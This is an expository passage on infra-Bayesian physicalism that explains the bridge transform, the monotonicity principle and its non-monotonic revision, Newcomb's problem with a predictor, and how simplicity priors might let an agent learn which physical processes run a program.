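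Under this theory, an agent works out where it might be by considering which inputs its code receives instead of which objects it might be, so it never has to ask whether it is the bomb. But the theory also counts a predictor who proves on paper that the agent will one-box as running *f* on *x*, because the proof settles *f*(*x*). Ogren accepts similar results in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), where arranging 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid makes the universe compute 7 × 9. Those who think a proof couldn't be conscious will want a stricter definition of running a program.

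### More programs are always better

In the original version of the theory, the bridge transform can show that a program is running but not that one isn't, so it can never rule out that a rock is running *f*. Whenever a hypothesis allows a physical state to leave several computational universes open, it also allows the state to leave fewer of them open, as with {0} and {0, 1} for the lamp. Kosoy and Appel defend this by arguing that a more detailed description of the world might reveal programs that the current one misses. Even a description in terms of quantum fields might leave out something smaller that is running them.

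This puts a strange limit on what the agent can want. Suppose a computer is simulating someone in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if that program is running anywhere and 0 if it isn't. If the agent unplugs the computer, the program might still be running somewhere else. Since the agent goes by the worst case, it expects a loss of 10 whether or not it unplugs the computer, so it has no reason to unplug it.

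Wanting a program not to run therefore has no effect on the agent's choices. Kosoy and Appel turn this into a requirement called the monotonicity principle, under which the agent's loss must never increase when more programs run. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room. Seeing neither must be at least as bad as seeing one, and seeing one must be at least as bad as seeing both, even if something terrible happens in the green room. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about.

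Kosoy has called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. She and Appel suggested that humans may not reason as perfect physicalists, or that the formalism may be wrong. They also suggested that an agent may never be sure that death is the end, so its fear of something worse than death could be a belief about what comes afterwards. Their other suggestion was that we might have to accept the principle and its consequences.

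The principle also affects *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which models an agent that makes and records observations, and asks which histories of observations some version of the agent goes through. The highest probability that a given history occurs is always 1, so the post instead uses the highest probability that it doesn't occur. This is close to 1 for histories that are very unlikely under standard quantum mechanics and close to 0 for very likely ones. The post gives counterexamples showing that the correspondence isn't exact.

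### A version that can rule programs out

Ogren's post presents a revision, with mathematics by Kosoy, that drops the monotonicity principle. The new formula, the conservative bridge transform, takes the distributions the old formula allows and keeps only those that leave as much open as possible, plus any distributions the swaps produce from them. A program now counts as running only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must be running.

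For the lamp that is always off, only {0, 1} remains, so the program isn't running. If the agent unplugs the computer that simulates someone in agony, and its hypothesis contains no other reason for the program to run, the agent's loss falls from 10 to 0. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about all of them, whereas Kosoy and Appel's original loss function counted only the copy that was best off. This version matches the covariation test better because it definitively rules out a rock whose temperature doesn't depend on *f*(*x*).

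But the revision loses a property of the original formula. Suppose the agent starts with the hypothesis that the lamp is off whatever the output is, and then becomes certain that the output is 0. Under the original formula, this only removes possibilities, since the program might have been running all along. Under the new one, the agent goes from being sure that the program isn't running to being sure that it is, although it has learned nothing new about the lamp. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a similar example and acknowledges the loss. The revision therefore gives the same result as the original for programs whose output is already known.

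### Is the circle broken?

Kosoy and Appel define the bridge transform without referring to instances, so the definition isn't circular. But a hypothesis already specifies which outputs go with which physical states. The table compares three hypotheses about Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where Φ describes the predictor's printout and a rock's temperature at noon. To keep the table short, it includes only cases where the rock is warm or its temperature follows *f*(*x*).

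| Hypothesis | State if *f*(*x*) is "one-box" | State if *f*(*x*) is "two-box" | What settles *f*(*x*)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither follows *f*(*x*) | Prints "one-box", rock warm | Prints "one-box", rock warm | Nothing |
| Only the printout follows it | Prints "one-box", rock warm | Prints "two-box", rock warm | The printout |
| Both follow it | Prints "one-box", rock warm | Prints "two-box", rock cool | The printout and the rock |

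Each hypothesis implies whatever dependence someone built into it, just as every list of instances passed the covariation test. Instead of choosing which instances to list, we now choose between hypotheses.

Kosoy may not regard this as a fault. She has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, partly because it implies that a physical theory means nothing until we combine it with beliefs about mathematics. On this view, the correspondence between physical states and outputs is part of a physical theory, and we shouldn't expect to derive it from the rest of the theory. We would then decide which processes run *f* much as we answer other questions about the world, by weighing evidence and preferring simple theories. This is progress only if evidence and simplicity can pick out the right hypothesis.

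### Could an agent learn the right hypothesis?

Kosoy told Filan that the agent should start with a prior that allows every kind of link between computations and physical states, including none, but gives simpler hypotheses more weight. In the Solomonoff prior, which she takes as a model, each additional bit needed to write down a hypothesis roughly halves its weight. Suppose it takes ten more bits to say that a lamp displays the outputs of a particular series of programs than to say that it flickers at random. The hypothesis with the link starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the random one. If each program outputs 0 or 1, a random lamp would match the next output half the time, so each match doubles the relative weight of the link. After ten matches the two hypotheses are equally likely, and after twenty the link is 1,024 times more likely.

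So an agent that can run programs on a reliable computer and compare their outputs with the lamp can learn such a link. But a functional agent facing the predictor for the first time can't check the link by running *f* on its own situation, because that would amount to making the decision. A single match would also outweigh only a small difference in the prior, so the agent has to generalise from other computers and other programs.

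The agent can ignore the rock on grounds of simplicity. Kosoy gives the example of an AI that wonders, after somebody throws a towel over its camera, whether the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. The idea is simple in terms of pixels but extremely contrived in physical terms, since nothing in physics makes that camera special. It would be similarly contrived to suppose that a rock's temperature follows *f*(*x*), because a hypothesis that explains the temperature by the sun and the air would need an exception for one rock and one program.

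Simplicity less clearly favours a link with the predictor's computer. A hypothesis could describe how the printout is produced, transistor by transistor, without mentioning *f*, and pair the same printout with both values of *f*(*x*). The agent would then treat the printout as fixed and take both boxes. A hypothesis that uses the output of *f* to describe the printout might be shorter, especially if many computers run *f*, but Kosoy and Appel don't prove that it would be. They list finding a natural simplicity prior for their hypotheses as an open problem.

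Kosoy has since sketched a formal theory in which a machine generates the physical history and can look up the outputs of programs as it does so. The machine can rule out a computational universe only if one of its lookups would have given a different answer there. By this standard, a program runs if the history depends on looking up its output. This would exclude the rock but include a printout that the machine produces by looking up *f*. A machine that computes the printout itself doesn't need to look up *f*, so whether *f* counts as running still depends on which machine is simplest.

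Neither version of the theory has a proof that the agent will learn the right hypothesis. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy's later work on this gap focuses on learning mathematics, because an agent exploring the physical world may do something irreversible before it has learned enough to avoid it. In that work, the agent learns what programs output, but its beliefs about which programs the universe runs come from a fixed prior. Kosoy also expects that, even without the monotonicity principle, an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.
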